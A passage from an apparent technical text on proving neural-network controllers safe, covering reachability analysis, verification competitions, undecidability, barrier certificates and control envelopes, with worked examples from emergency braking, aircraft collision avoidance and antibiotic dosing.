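A simple analysis treats speed and braking as independent, so it gives a lowest new speed of 18 − 0.5 × 8 = 14 m/s and a highest of 20 − 0.5 × 5.5 = 17.25 m/s. But no car at 20 m/s brakes at only 5.5 m/s². The network commands that braking for a car 50 metres away at 18 m/s. At 50 metres and 20 m/s it commands 7.5 m/s², which slows the car to 16.25 m/s. The true range of new speeds is therefore 14 to 16.25 m/s.

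The extra 1 m/s matters mainly because the next step starts from the enlarged set. The table continues the calculation for five steps, using a box to represent the set at each step. Values after the first row are rounded.

| Time (s) | True speeds (m/s) | Speeds in the box (m/s) | True smallest distance (m) | Smallest distance in the box (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 to 16.25 | 14 to 17.25 | 30 | 30 |
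| 1.0 | 10.9 to 13.1 | 10.0 to 15.4 | 22.0 | 21.4 |
| 1.5 | 8.4 to 10.5 | 6.0 to 14.6 | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| 2.0 | 6.4 to 8.6 | 2.0 to 14.6 | 11.6 | 6.4 |
| 2.5 | 4.6 to 7.0 | −2.0 to 14.6 | 8.4 | −0.9 |

After 2.5 seconds the box reaches past the obstacle, although every real car is still at least 8.4 metres from the obstacle. The box also includes a car reversing at 2 m/s. The error grows because a larger set of states allows a larger range of commands, which makes the next set larger. By 1.5 seconds the box is so large that the network's command could be anything from 0 to 8 m/s², so the analysis no longer gives any information about what the controller does.

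*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) describes two sources of this kind of error. One is the *dependency problem*, which loosened the interval bounds in the previous section because interval arithmetic treated two appearances of the same quantity as independent. Here the speed v appears in the update both directly and through the command a.

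The *wrapping effect* arises because a box may not match the shape of the set of possible states. If two quantities are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, the possible states form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around that line is a square. In the braking example, the only car still 41 metres away after half a second is travelling at 15.25 m/s, yet the box also contains a car at 41 metres and 14 m/s. Nearly all of the error in the table comes from lost dependence rather than wrapping. If the analysis computed each range exactly before drawing a box, the speeds after one second would run from 10.75 to 13.25 m/s, which is 0.25 m/s wider than the true range. Wrapping is more serious in plants that turn, such as a car changing its heading, because a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it.

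### Sets that remember where they came from

The remedy for lost dependence is to carry formulas from step to step where the simple analysis carries ranges. A *zonotope* does this with shared symbols. Write the starting states as

d = 45 + 5p,  v = 19 + q

where p and q can each take any value from −1 to 1. The input to the network's first unit is then z = 7.75 − 1.25p + q. The second unit can be active or inactive, so the analysis encloses it between two parallel lines and adds a third symbol, r, for the position between them. After half a second the state is

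d⁺ = 35.5 + 5p − 0.5q

v⁺ = 15.35 + 0.35p + 0.72q + 0.28r

with rounded coefficients. The new speed lies between 14 and 16.7 m/s, which is better than the box's 17.25 but still above the true 16.25. The larger benefit comes later, because distance and speed share p and q and the next step can therefore cancel terms. After 2.5 seconds, the zonotope gives speeds of 4.6 to 7.1 m/s and a smallest distance of 8.4 metres. The false alarm is gone.

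Every undecided ReLU adds a symbol, so a long analysis of a large network accumulates many symbols. Tools then merge the less important ones, which saves memory but loses some precision.

Zonotopes suit the braking car because its plant equations are linear. Many plants have equations with sines or products of state variables, which straight-line formulas approximate poorly. A *Taylor model* describes the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Polynomial zonotopes can also represent curved sets. The polynomial is accurate only near the point where the tool constructs it, so these methods often divide the starting set into smaller regions. Evans and Armellin explain that halving the region divides the error bound by 2ⁿ⁺¹ for a polynomial of order n, or by 32 for the fourth-order polynomials they use.

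Akinwande and colleagues distinguish *concrete* from *symbolic* reachability. Concrete reachability encloses the state in a new box at every time step, as in the table above, although it can compute each box much more carefully. Symbolic reachability expresses later states in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, so it preserves how states at different times depend on each other. It needs more computation because its formulas include several copies of the network and the plant.

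The tool CLIPPER unrolls the closed loop over the whole horizon into one long network in which plant equations alternate with copies of the controller. It places upper and lower linear bounds on each nonlinear plant equation, as it does on each ReLU. A first concrete pass determines how large those bounds have to be. If a check fails, CLIPPER bounds the unrolled system symbolically and splits it into smaller cases.

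### Where to split, and in which direction to work

Splitting the starting set reduces all of these errors, but the number of pieces grows as quickly with the number of state variables as it did with the number of network inputs. CLIPPER can also split the set at a later time, when the enclosure has become too loose. In one experiment, its developers allowed 96 pieces both with and without these later splits. The final sets were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller with later splits than with splits of the starting set alone, but the computation took somewhat longer.

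It can also split on the state of a ReLU, but on the standard control benchmarks it never did. Most of the error came from the plant equations. For a simulated car with a 500-unit controller, only seven of the 500 units could be in either state during the first pass. In the previous section, by contrast, such undecided units were the main difficulty. A better network verifier alone would therefore help little with these systems.

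Shortening the chain of forward steps also limits accumulated error. A *backward* analysis starts from the harmful states and finds the earlier states that could lead to them. In the half-second braking model, a car 4 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s will be past it at the next step whatever the network commands. The forward analysis then only has to show that no car can reach such a state.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* combines forward and backward analysis. For an avoid property, it computes forward reachable sets over most of the horizon, then works backward over the last few steps to find every state that may still reach harm. The system is safe if the forward sets contain no harmful states and the last forward set does not overlap the backward set. To prove that a system reaches a goal, FABRIC must show that the last forward set lies inside a set of states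 that are certain to reach the goal. Over-approximating that backward set would be unsound because it might include states that miss the goal.

Backward analysis has to consider the whole operating range, because the state one step before a crash could be anywhere in it, whereas forward analysis begins with a small starting set. FABRIC first computes a large set of possible predecessor states, then repeats the calculation inside that set until the set stops shrinking much. For a model of a rotating aircraft, this made the set about 200 times smaller.

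Whether FABRIC is faster than forward analysis alone depends on the problem. With the largest controller for a simulated car, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds for 50 time steps. FABRIC ran 47 steps forward and three backward, and took 385 seconds for the goal property and 409 for the avoid property. Forward analysis covers both properties in a single run, so its time should be compared with FABRIC's total of about 793 seconds. On an easier problem, a cart attached to a spring, forward analysis took 2 to 3 seconds and FABRIC was several times slower. For the rotating aircraft, FABRIC was faster on the avoid property and slower on the goal property.

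### A crash that the analysis exposes

Reachability analysis is also useful when the controller is unsafe. Suppose an engineer widens the braking scenario so the car can start anywhere from 40 to 80 metres away, still at 16 to 24 m/s. The hardest start is 40 metres away at 24 m/s. Full braking at 8 m/s² would stop this car in 24²/(2 × 8) = 36 metres, so a safe command sequence exists.

The network does not follow it. The network brakes fully at first, but begins to ease off after 1.6 seconds, when z falls below 8. The car is then 11.3 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10.8 m/s, so continued full braking would stop it in 7.3 metres. Instead, the car hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s, 3.8 seconds after the start.

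A set-based analysis would first find an overlap with the obstacle for the whole starting set. After the set was split, the pieces far from this corner would clear the obstacle, while those around it would keep overlapping however small they became. That pattern suggests a real failure, and a simulation from the corner confirms it.

Like α,β-CROWN, closed-loop tools often look for a failure first. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If a run breaks the specification, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and does not count as proof (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Another tool, JuliaReach, starts from the highest value of every state variable, which was enough to find a violation in an aircraft model within seven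 control periods.

Engineers can also map which starting states are safe. Starting 40 metres from the obstacle, the braking car is safe for ten seconds if its initial speed is 21 m/s, but at 22 m/s it touches the obstacle after 8.3 seconds, moving at 8 centimetres per second. The boundary between safe and unsafe starting speeds at that distance is therefore somewhere between 21 and 22 m/s.

### From emergency braking to spacecraft

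Tran, Cai and colleagues produced a map of this kind for an emergency-braking controller in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019). They trained the controller with deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous commands such as brake force. They then used star sets to search for the starting conditions at which their analysis could no longer establish safety, and determined the whole region of safe starts. An older method based on general polyhedra could not prove the safety properties, which was early evidence that the choice of set can decide whether a proof succeeds.

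Since 2019, a yearly "friendly competition" called ARCH-COMP has compared tools on closed-loop problems with neural controllers. It does not rank the entrants. Its counterpart, VNN-COMP, tests networks in isolation. The four entrants in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN's linear bounds to the closed loop and uses Taylor models for the plant.

The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. The following car starts 79 to 100 metres behind at about 30 m/s and must keep a prescribed gap for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, the slowest in 3.2 seconds. The range of starting conditions is narrow, however, because each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s.

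CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations for the aircraft model and for one of two controllers that balance a double pendulum. The VerticalCAS benchmark is a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Its specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools analysed simpler versions in which the pilot always chooses the middle option or always the worst one. With the worst option, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for the slowest of four initial descents and found near-collisions for the other three. These near-collisions show that the system also violates the original specification, but the proofs cover only the simplified pilot behaviour.

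Two benchmarks remained unsolved as posed. In one, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its commands every 0.02 seconds, which gives errors many chances to accumulate. CORA solved it only after shrinking every side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. In the other, a controller trained by reinforcement learning docks a spacecraft, which must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial speeds.

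Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also very small at the closest and fastest corner of the starting set, where the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. An enclosure that adds even 0.01 m/s there overlaps the unsafe region.

Between 2025 and 2026, the tools mainly got faster. The organisers report essentially the same sets of verified, falsified and unknown cases in both years. JuliaReach's time for one double-pendulum proof fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rebuilt its Taylor-model software.

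CLIPPER, published in September 2026, extended what tools could prove in discrete time. Akinwande and colleagues used Euler's method to convert nine of the ARCH-COMP 2025 systems, which gave 12 instances. Sampling indicated that four of the specifications do not hold after this conversion. CLIPPER certified six of the remaining eight, and CORA certified five. The table compares their proof times, in seconds, with those from the 2026 competition, where the plants remained in continuous time. The two sets of times come from different computers.

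| Task | State variables | CORA, continuous | CROWN-Reach, continuous | CORA, discrete | CLIPPER, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 60.4 | 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in bounds | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Steered car | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 13.3 | 79.1 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | not proved | 3.5 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | 265.1 | 865.1 |
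| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.4 | 105.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result | not proved | not proved |

No tool in the discrete comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking problem. In continuous time, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the quadrotor property, though CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or one trillionth of the volume.

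CLIPPER's lead therefore applies to discrete time. Its developers had to modify CROWN-Reach for their comparison because that tool has no discrete mode, and the modified version certified only one of the eight instances. They checked the competitors' settings against those used in the competition, but an independent test would be stronger evidence. The two robot controllers have networks of the same size and were tested on the same robot with the same starting set. CORA's proof in continuous time took about 180 times as long for the controller with standard training as for the robust one, which had been trained on whole sets of states. Engineers can thus make the proof easier by changing how they train the network.

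The treatment of time can even change whether a system meets its specification. In one benchmark, a single pendulum must stay within a given range of angles from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does for a continuous plant whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds. The specification fails for the Euler version of the same plant, and also in immrax's analysis, where the controller updates continuously. These results are consistent because they describe three slightly different systems.

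All of the competition's controllers are small, with at most about a thousand units. Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on a much harder emergency-braking system, which estimates the situation from camera images. A second neural network generates the images, and four variables represent changes in their appearance. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and their methods had neither found a crash nor proved safety in 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, some from the equations of motion alone, leaving 2,752 open. So a controller that uses images is still beyond complete analysis, even with only two state variables, distance and speed.

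When a spacecraft's motion is smooth, the analysis can cover a long flight. Evans and Armellin studied a network with five hidden layers of 32 units that steers a spacecraft to a meeting point with another over about 3.3 hours. They wanted to know how close the spacecraft comes to its target. The moment of closest approach differs from run to run, so they expressed the closest approach directly as a polynomial in the starting position, which is more informative than comparing all the runs at one fixed time.

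Their criterion combined errors in position and velocity, scaled to 5 metres and 0.01 m/s. The starting positions formed a rectangle of 110 by 300 metres, which the method divided into 35 regions. It assessed 30 of them as acceptable, covering 92.2% of the rectangle, and the unacceptable ones lay along one edge. This is strong evidence but not a strict proof, because the method estimates the polynomial's error by fitting a curve to the sizes of its coefficients and extrapolating to the next order. A rigorous Taylor model would instead compute an interval guaranteed to contain the error.

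### Why no algorithm can settle every case

All of these results have a time horizon. Without one, reachability is *undecidable* for ReLU controllers, as Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024). This means that no algorithm can give a correct yes-or-no answer in finite time for every such system. The result holds even for trivial plants and for networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs.

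Three numbers are enough because they can hold the complete state of a simple computer called a *two-counter machine*. Its program has numbered lines, and its two counters store whole numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. One of the three numbers is the current line number, and the other two are the counter values. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can be programmed to perform any computation.

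A ReLU network can calculate the machine's next state. For a non-negative whole number c, 1 − ReLU(c) + ReLU(c − 1) equals 1 if c is zero and 0 otherwise, so the network can test whether a counter is zero. It can detect the current line in a similar way and then add or subtract 1. A longer program needs wider layers but not more of them. The plant only has to store the three outputs and return them as the next inputs.

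Let the harmful set be every state in which the program has reached its final line. The closed loop reaches this set if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that solved every reachability problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so faster computers or tighter bounds cannot remove this limit.

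The theorem rules out a universal verifier for unlimited time. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular controller is safe, and many controllers are much simpler than an arbitrary computer program. The theorem also allows a sound verifier that can return "unknown".

Proofs over a fixed number of steps avoid the problem. If the plant is linear, as in the Euler model of the braking car, T steps of the closed loop amount to one larger ReLU network, made of T copies of the controller joined by the plant equations. This network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive units, so the complete methods of the previous section can in principle always determine whether those steps are safe. The braking network has two units, so the 20 copies needed for ten seconds of half-second steps have 40 units and at most 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Good bounds would eliminate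 most of them. For nonlinear plants, an answer is not generally guaranteed, but a sound enclosure of the reachable states that contains no unsafe states still proves safety over those steps.

The proof covers only the time up to the horizon. The braking car that starts 40 metres from the obstacle at 21 m/s passes the ten-second check. If the run continues, the car touches the obstacle after almost 16 seconds, at about a millimetre per second. That contact is harmless in practice, but no ten-second analysis could have found it. Excluding later collisions requires a different kind of argument that covers all future times at once.

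## Can safety be proved for all time?

Engineers can prove safety for all time by finding a set of states that contains no harmful state and that the closed loop cannot leave. A car that starts inside this set never reaches a harmful state, so engineers don't have to compute its path over time.

Such a set is called an *invariant set*. A *barrier certificate* is a function h of the state that proves a set invariant. Here h is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it, and it has to meet three conditions:

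1. h ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. h < 0 at every harmful state.
3. Wherever h = 0, h′ ≥ 0 under every allowed disturbance.

The value h′ is the rate at which h changes as the plant moves under the controller's commands. Because h changes continuously, a run can reach a harmful state only by passing through h = 0, and the condition on h′ prevents that. None of the conditions depends on time, so the proof covers runs of any length.

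If h′ is zero on the boundary, the proof also requires the equations of motion to vary with the state at a bounded rate, without jumps. ReLU networks with ordinary plant equations satisfy this. Many tools require the stronger condition h′ ≥ −λh throughout the set, for some positive λ, so that h can fall only slowly near zero.

### The braking car, for all time

For the braking car, take h = 0.5d − v. It is positive when the speed in metres per second is less than half the distance in metres. In every collision d is negative and v is positive, so h is negative, as required.

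On the boundary h = 0, the distance is 2v. The network's input is then z = v − 0.25 × 2v = 0.5v. At speeds up to 16 m/s this is at most 8, so the network brakes at a = 0.5v, and

h′ = 0.5d′ − v′ = −0.5v + a = 0.

A car on this boundary moves along it, with its speed staying at half its distance as both shrink towards zero. A car inside the boundary cannot cross it.

The set also needs edges at v = 16 and v = 0. The network never commands acceleration, so a car at 16 m/s cannot go faster. For a stationary car, z is zero or negative, so the command is zero and the car stays where it is. The set of states with v between 0 and the smaller of 16 and d/2 is therefore invariant. It contains no collision, because d is never negative in it.

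The proof does not establish whether a state outside the set is safe. A car 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s is outside the set because it is too fast, yet the formula in the first section shows that it never reaches the obstacle. A car 30 metres away at the same speed is also outside the set, and it crashes.

Most of the original starting set, from 60 to 80 metres and 16 to 24 m/s, also lies outside the invariant set. But every car in it slows to 16 m/s within two seconds, and its speed is then still less than half its distance. All the cars are then in the invariant set, so a reachability analysis only has to cover those two seconds. Together, the reachability analysis and the invariant set prove the original specification for all time, and errors have little time to accumulate over such a short horizon.

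### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system converges to a target state. It is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run until the system settles there. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction behaves roughly like this.

A barrier certificate does not prove convergence, since a drone that circles forever inside a safe region satisfies all three conditions. Convergence alone does not make a system safe either, because a drone can hit the ground before returning to its hover point. However, a Lyapunov function never rises, so the states where it is below a chosen level form an invariant set. If that set contains no harmful state, the function also proves safety.

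*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) applies this to a hovering four-rotor drone. The researchers built a small library of conventional controllers that all share one Lyapunov function, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm selects which one to run at each moment. No order of switching can take the drone out of the invariant set, so the guarantee holds even during training, when many of the algorithm's selections are poor. However, the algorithm can only select controllers from the library.

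### How to find a certificate

The braking certificate was easy to derive by hand because the network has two units. For larger networks, researchers search for a certificate iteratively. They propose a candidate for h, often a polynomial or a second neural network, and a verifier checks the conditions over the whole range of states. If a condition fails, the verifier returns a state that violates it. The researchers add that state to the training data, fit a new candidate and run the verifier again.

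Suppose the search for the braking car begins with h = d − v. The verifier could return the counterexample of 10 metres and 10 m/s, where h = 0. The network brakes at 7.5 m/s² there, so h′ = −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, and the candidate fails. The next candidate might be h = 0.5d − v, with no limit on speed. It fails at 40 metres and 20 m/s, where even full braking gives h′ = −10 + 8 = −2. Limiting the speed to 16 m/s removes this counterexample, and the check succeeds.

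A failed check can mean that h was a poor choice or that the controller is unsafe. Here the failure was partly due to the controller, because the car that starts 10 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s hits it two seconds later. If no candidate h works, engineers can also retrain the controller on the same counterexamples.

Checking is the slow part because, to compute h′, the verifier must multiply the slope of h by the plant equations, which contain the network, and the result is usually nonlinear. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reported that researchers had verified learned certificates for continuous-time systems only with very simple linear controllers. Comparable work on guarantees without a time limit had not gone beyond networks of about 30 units.

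A reachability analysis can also find an invariant set if it runs until it produces no new states. Once a newly computed set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, later steps can't add anything, so that union is invariant. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses this method for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

Whether this happens depends on the shape of the sets. In one example, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s, starting 20 to 40 metres behind. Boxes again lost the dependence between quantities and gave a false alarm. Octagons bounded the distance between the cars, but they also bounded the cars' positions along the road. Since the cars never stop driving, each new set was in a new place and the analysis would have run forever. A shape that bounded the distance but not the absolute positions gave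 an invariant set. The procedure may never finish on other problems, which is consistent with the undecidability theorem in the previous section.

### Training a controller so that it can be verified

A neural network trained without regard to verification can be practically impossible to verify afterwards. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) therefore put the verifier inside the training loop. They aimed to prove safety over a fixed number of steps, because invariance had proved extremely hard to achieve for all but the simplest plants.

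The method starts from a conventionally trained controller and divides the starting set into cells. For each cell, α,β-CROWN bounds the states the system can reach after one step. If the bounds overlap the unsafe region, the training algorithm adds a penalty that depends on the size of the overlap and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. Training then moves on to two steps, three steps and so on. The algorithm also keeps a list of cells that came close to failing and continues to train on them, so that progress at step 30 does not undo the result at step 10.

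Some cells may still fail at the end. Wu and colleagues grouped these by the kind of violation, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and fine-tuned a copy of the controller for each group. The starting state determines which copy runs. They needed one controller for lane following and four for flying a simplified drone around fixed obstacles.

The table compares their results with the best results from six existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. The "steps" columns give the number of steps for which the verifier could prove safety from every starting state. The best step count and the best reward among the existing methods may come from different ones.

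| Task | Steps, verified training | Steps, best existing method | Reward, verified training | Reward, best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

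Only lane following lost much performance. On that task, one existing method did almost as well by another measure. The verifier proved 99.8% of its starting cells safe for 80 steps, but could prove the whole starting set safe for only seven. Much of the gain from verified training on this task comes from the last fraction of a percent of cells, which a deterministic guarantee must cover.

The guarantee for lane following ends at step 80. Wu and colleagues simulated 500-step episodes from ten million sampled starting states and found no violation on any task, which is good evidence about the later steps but not proof. They call the weaker, finite-time guarantee a key limitation. An 80-step proof would extend to all time if it also showed that every car ends back inside the starting set, because the proof would then apply again from there. Their plant models are also neural networks, which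 only approximate the physics of the cars and drones and include no disturbances.

Later work has returned to invariance, so far on small problems. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports training a network to keep a system inside a non-convex region, where the straight line between two safe states may pass through an unsafe one. The system was a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the controller sets directly. Training succeeded after 625 iterations, but it failed to reach a safe solution with a simpler optimiser or too high a learning rate.

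*ShardNet* (2026) describes controllers that can only give commands from a permitted set. In one experiment, a *Q-network*, which reinforcement learning uses to score commands, defined the set of states that the controller must not leave. No simulated run broke a safety constraint with a verified Q-network, but with an unverified one, 0.667% of runs did and 0.167% left the supposedly invariant set. Building a controller around an invariant set therefore helps only as far as the set really is invariant.

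### Proving the rules first and the network second

The proofs so far have analyzed the network and the plant together. It is often easier to work out first which commands are safe, then check whether the network always gives one of them.

The half-second model of the braking car shows how this works. In discrete time the car jumps from one state to the next, so checking the boundary is not enough. Every state in the set must lead to another state in the set. For commands between 0 and 8 m/s², a little algebra turns this into

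2.5v − d ≤ a ≤ 2v.

The formula does not depend on the network, and any controller that obeys it everywhere in the set is safe forever. At 30 metres and 10 m/s, it permits every command from no braking to full braking. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, it requires braking of at least 5 m/s², and the network commands exactly 5 m/s². A network verifier can check the rule for the whole set as an ordinary input-output property. Such properties do not normally prove safe behaviour, as the second section showed, but this one does because it comes from an invariant set.

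The range of permitted commands is a *control envelope*. For realistic plants, logicians prove envelopes safe in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs, which usually work by induction. The invariant holds at the start and each round of control and motion preserves it, so it holds after any number of rounds. Quantities such as braking power and reaction time can remain symbols, so one proof covers many cars.

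Teuber and colleagues' VerSAILLE method connects these proofs to neural networks. It turns a proved envelope into an arithmetic condition on the state and the command. A network verifier then searches the invariant set for a state where the network's command breaks the condition. If no such state exists, the guarantee holds for the network for all time. The method doesn't compute a chain of reachable sets, so it avoids the accumulated errors that make long horizons difficult.

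However, standard network verifiers cannot check these conditions directly, because they accept only linear conditions in a simple format. Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, and a realistic envelope joins dozens of such formulas with "and" and "or". A companion method, Mosaic, encloses each nonlinear condition between linear ones and divides the inputs into pieces, so that an existing verifier can handle each piece.

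The linear conditions can produce false counterexamples, which Mosaic filters out with an SMT solver. Around each counterexample is a region where no ReLU changes state and the network is therefore linear, so the solver can test the original curved condition there without analysing the whole network. This makes Mosaic complete for ReLU networks. On an aircraft problem, straightforward rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic needed about 19,000.

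### Aircraft that climb or descend to avoid a collision

The aircraft problem is vertical collision avoidance, as in the VerticalCAS benchmark of the previous section. The system here uses a separate network for each previous advisory, each with 270 ReLU units in six layers. An earlier group had already proved an envelope for this kind of system. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of the networks against that envelope for intruders in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds left before a near-collision.

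| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
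| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

"Safe" means that the network's advice never leads to a near-collision if the encounter starts inside the invariant set. Like the earlier proof, the analysis ignored the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed. Each new advisory also determines which network runs next, so the safety of two networks out of eight does not establish that the whole system is safe.

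The failures are still useful to engineers because the list of unsafe regions is complete for intruders in level flight, so they know where to retrain the networks or use a different controller. In one failure, the pilot has been told to climb, but the network advises a descent instead. Six seconds later, the aircraft has a near-collision that it could have avoided.

The same researchers trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input range because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

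### A car on a highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies a car that shares a single straight lane with one other car. Neither car reverses or exceeds a speed limit. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its brakes guarantee a minimum deceleration. The other car may accelerate or brake at any time within its physical limits.

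When the controlled car is behind, the central rule is that it must always be able to stop short of where the other car would stop under its hardest braking. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car is guaranteed only 5 m/s². The front car needs about 56 metres to stop and the rear car needs 90. The gap must therefore be more than 34 metres, plus a car's length and an allowance for reaction time.

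A proof checked in KeYmaera X shows that a car following the rules never collides, however long the trip. A second proof covers the case where the controlled car is in front. Both proofs exclude starting positions from which a crash is unavoidable.

The researchers then trained two networks with reinforcement learning, and neither followed the rules for driving behind another car. For the first, the verifier listed 14,917 regions where the network broke the rules. Breaking a rule does not always cause a crash, because later commands or the other driver may prevent one. When the researchers simulated an example from each region, 538 led to crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 led to crashes when the car in front braked hard. They concluded that the network's training had rarely included hard braking.

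They trained the second network with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in which the car in front braked hard, so ordinary testing would have suggested the problem was solved. The verifier still found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rules, and simulations from those regions produced thousands of crashes. The guarantee for all time therefore applies to the rules, not to either network. Engineers can use the rules to override a network while it drives, which a later section covers.

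### Doses of an antibiotic

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verified a complete closed loop with a much simpler plant. Its network sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that treats severe infections but can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration gets too high. The plant model treats the body as one well-mixed volume. After each oral dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then declines, and the contributions of successive doses add up.

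The claim is that the total concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the network gives. The proof is by induction. The model requires a long enough interval between doses that every earlier dose has passed its peak when a new one is due, so the concentration left over from earlier doses can only fall. The total therefore stays within the limit if the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose does not exceed it. For example, if the limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak.

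The time of the peak depends on the patient but not on the dose, so the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. This makes the condition linear in the network's output, and the solver Marabou could check it for all permitted concentrations, temperatures, white blood cell counts, ages and weights. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the induction.

The network learned from a rule-based dosing scheme for 50 simulated patients, without reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not evaluate how well it treats an infection. The safety property does not require effective treatment, since a controller that gave almost no drug would also stay within the limit. The model assumes oral doses, although hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. The formal total also omits any drug in the blood before the first dose, but the same argument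 should extend to that drug if its concentration is already falling.

Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The proof also assumes specific values for the patient's absorption rate, elimination rate and blood volume. If a patient's kidneys clear the drug more slowly than assumed, the concentration can exceed the limit even though the network satisfies the verified condition.

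## What does a proof assume about the real system?

The vancomycin proof holds only for patients who match its plant equations, and every proof about a controller has a similar limit. Engineers prove things about a description of the machine, and the real machine may differ from it in its physics, sensors, timing, arithmetic or weights. The verifier may also contain a bug. These failures can happen even in scenarios that engineers have listed and analysed, so they are a separate problem from scenarios that no description covers.

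### When the road is wetter than the equations

The equations in the braking example assume that the brakes deliver whatever deceleration the network commands, up to 8 m/s². Suppose a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s². A car travelling at 16 m/s, 32 metres from the obstacle, is in the invariant set from the previous section, so according to the proof it never crashes.

On the wet road, the car hits the obstacle. The network first commands braking at 8 m/s², but the car slows at only 4 m/s². After 2.8 seconds the car is 2.7 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 4.7 m/s. The command then drops below 4 m/s², so the car brakes even less and hits the obstacle 0.8 seconds later at about 2.2 m/s. This start lies on the edge of the invariant set, but a car that starts one metre farther back also crashes, at about 1.5 m/s.

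To repair the proof, engineers can include the limit as a parameter. Let b be the greatest deceleration that the road allows, up to 8 m/s². On the boundary of the set, where d = 2v, the network commands 0.5v. The car can follow this command only if 0.5v is at most b, so the condition h′ ≥ 0 holds only at speeds up to 2b. The invariant set becomes

0 ≤ v ≤ min(2b, d/2).

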